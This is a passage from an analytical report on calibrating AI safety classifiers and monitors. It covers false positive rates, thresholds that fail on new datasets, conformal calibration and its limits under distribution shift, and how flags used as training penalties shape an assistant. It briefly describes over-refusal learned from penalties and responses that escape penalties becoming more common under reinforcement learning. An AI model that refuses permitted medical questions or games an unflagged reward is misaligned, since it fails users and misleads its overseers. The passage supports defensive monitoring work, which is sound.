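| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

All three classifiers flagged harmless security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues accept this and gave such questions little weight when comparing classifiers. But for someone who works in computer security, the false positive rate is closer to 7% or 14% than to the 0.2–0.7% that the average user sees.

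### Thresholds that stop working on other data

A threshold with an acceptable flag rate on one set of conversations can have quite a different rate on another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of similar messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. At a million prompts a day, that would mean 20,000 to 36,000 flags instead of 10,000.

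The two collections differ in ways that could matter. About 79% of the LMSYS messages were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat messages, and 28% of the LMSYS messages had personal details blanked out. To bring the flag rate on LMSYS down to 1%, Karne had to set thresholds that flagged only 0.2–0.5% of WildChat, and the monitors then missed more harm. In a test on 344 harmful requests that a chat model was sometimes willing to answer, the classifier WildGuard missed 258, up from 177.

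Anthropic saw the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. A public chat dataset can therefore make a classifier look either stricter or more lenient than it will be in use. Developers with live traffic can measure the flag rate directly, but those who download an open classifier before launching a product cannot yet.

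A change in format can have a much larger effect. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, made by adding large amounts of harmless code to ordinary requests. One experimental probe design flagged 1.1% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones. The design they chose for further work flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

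The most extreme failure came from a tuning set with no harmless examples. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish classifier for five kinds of content and tuned it on a benchmark of 520 harmful texts, 505 of which involved crime. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores, and because so few texts didn't involve crime, flagging crime was rarely an error. Tuning put the crime threshold at 2.5% and also shrank the logits towards zero, which raised the score of a typical harmless text to about 30%. As a result, the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime.

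The fault was not visible in the classifier's benchmark score, and Górski and colleagues found it by testing on harmless text. The classifier scored 0.93 on an F1 measure that pools all the categories, but a classifier that called everything a crime scored 0.91 on a similar split. When they tuned the thresholds again on data that were 39% harmless, the false positive rate fell to 5.5%, but the average F1 score over the five categories fell from 0.70 to 0.50 on the original benchmark. They describe the new setting as deployable, but if only 0.1% of texts were harmful, a 5.5% false positive rate would make at least 98% of the flags wrong.

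### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from harmless examples alone, which is attractive when harmful ones are scarce. The developer scores *n* held-out cases known to be harmless. For each new case, the method counts how many of them score at least as high, and calculates

conformal p-value = (1 + number of harmless cases scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

One method decides whether to flag a new case by comparing its classifier score with the scores of known harmless cases. With 2,000 harmless cases and a target false-flag rate of, for example, 1%, the method flags the new case only if fewer than 20 of them score at least as high. If the new case is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among them, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%. This holds for any classifier, even if its scores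 are badly calibrated.

A target of 1% needs at least 99 harmless cases, and a target of 0.05%, the flag rate of Anthropic's newer system, needs at least 1,999. Someone also has to check that these cases are harmless. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, 2,000 unchecked responses would include about two harmful ones. With a 0.05% target, a new case has to score higher than all 2,000 to be flagged, so a single harmful response with a high score among them could stop the classifier from flagging most harm.

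*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 8,000 emails, half of them spam or phishing, with a target false positive rate of 1%. It compared the method with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set.

| Classifier | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal | False positives, conformal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
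| BERT, fine-tuned for the task | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal thresholds met the target in every case, but with GPT-4o they missed almost half of the unwanted emails. When asked for a probability, GPT-4o gave only ten different answers and Claude gave eleven, so many emails had the same score. A threshold can only fall between two of these values. For GPT-4o, the choice was between a false positive rate of 1.5%, which was above the target, and 0.1%. Averaging three answers per email gave more distinct scores, and recall rose to 73% with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

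The ordinary threshold's poor result with Claude is probably due more to these tied scores than to any general weakness. The validation set had 1,705 harmless emails, enough to measure a 1% rate to within about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 4.0%. An ordinary threshold set above all the tied scores might have done as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that conformal calibration doesn't improve how a classifier ranks emails, and that someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same thresholds by hand.

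The benefit was modest for BERT, which gave over 1,000 distinct scores. With 2% of emails unwanted, the conformal threshold reduced false flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 71% to 78%. But the guarantee covers only the false positive rate, and precision can be low even when that rate is 1%, as the opening detector shows.

The guarantee also holds on average over many possible sets of harmless cases, not for each set. With only 100 emails in the set, BERT's false positive rate averaged 0.6% but varied by about 0.6 percentage points between sets, so it exceeded the target for some of them.

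More seriously, the guarantee fails when new harmless cases come from a different source. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on harmless emails from the company Enron and tested it on harmless emails from another public collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when they calibrated it on the other collection and tested it on Enron. Claude's rate did not exceed the target in either direction. The BERT and GPT-4o overshoots resemble the ones Karne found with ordinary thresholds.

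In principle, a developer can adapt to such a change by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried this on four safety classifiers, and it failed on three without any error message. The method trains a simple model to tell old cases from new ones and sets the weights from its predictions. In those three classifiers, the internal representation of the text was so detailed that the model separated old from new perfectly. No old case then counted as similar to the new ones, so all the old cases got the same minimum weight and the adjustment had no effect. Simplifying the representation helped on the one kind of change that Leong retested.

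Changes are also difficult to detect. Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores shifts. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

### From thresholds back to training

Markov and colleagues note that moderation classifiers can also filter training data, and developers can use the same flags as penalties. The threshold then affects what the next assistant learns. The table uses the earlier example, in which 5% of responses are about medicines and all the false flags are on harmless answers about them.

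| Threshold | Harmful responses unflagged | Flags that are right | Harmless medicine answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter | 30 | 41% | 2% |
| Original | 10 | 8% | 20% |
| Looser | 5 | 4% | 50% |

Suppose the developer trains the assistant to imitate the responses that remain after filtering. The looser threshold leaves only 5 harmful examples among about 97,000. It also removes half of the harmless answers about medicines, but about 2,500 remain, and the removed answers aren't replaced with refusals. The assistant might get slightly worse at questions about medicines, but there is no particular reason to expect it to start refusing them.

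If flagged responses instead receive a penalty, the looser threshold penalizes half of all harmless answers about medicines, which makes refusing the safer choice for the assistant. The stricter threshold avoids most of this over-refusal but leaves 30 of the 100 harmful responses unpenalized. If those 30 are the subtle ones, such as the ibuprofen reply, the penalties teach the assistant nothing about the harms that users are also least likely to notice.

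A false flag therefore does more damage when it leads to a penalty than when it removes an example. Suppose that acting on a harmful response is worth 99 times as much as keeping a harmless one, and that penalizing a harmless response does ten times as much damage as dropping it. The formula then gives a threshold of 1% for filtering and 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, for penalties. Responses with a probability of harm between 1% and 9% would be worth dropping but not penalizing. Experts could also review them, as the Gemini model does for the probe's uncertain cases. In reinforcement learning, dropped responses can become more common because they earn no penalty, as Cursor discovered. None of these studies trained assistants with different thresholds, so the best values are unknown.

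A developer could avoid a sharp cut-off by making the penalty proportional to the calibrated probability of harm, as in the earlier reward example. Every error in the scores would then change the reward, not just errors near the threshold.

Training on a classifier's scores also makes the data used to set its threshold outdated. The developer measures the false positive rate on responses from the current assistant, but training then makes low-scoring responses more common, including harmful ones that the classifier scores too low. The next version's harmless responses no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a conformal guarantee no longer holds. Restoring it would require a new set of checked harmless responses for each version. For the 15 versions of Meta's chat characters, sets of 2,000 would have meant checking 30,000 responses. If new versions came every five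 hours, as at Cursor, experts would hardly have time to check each set.
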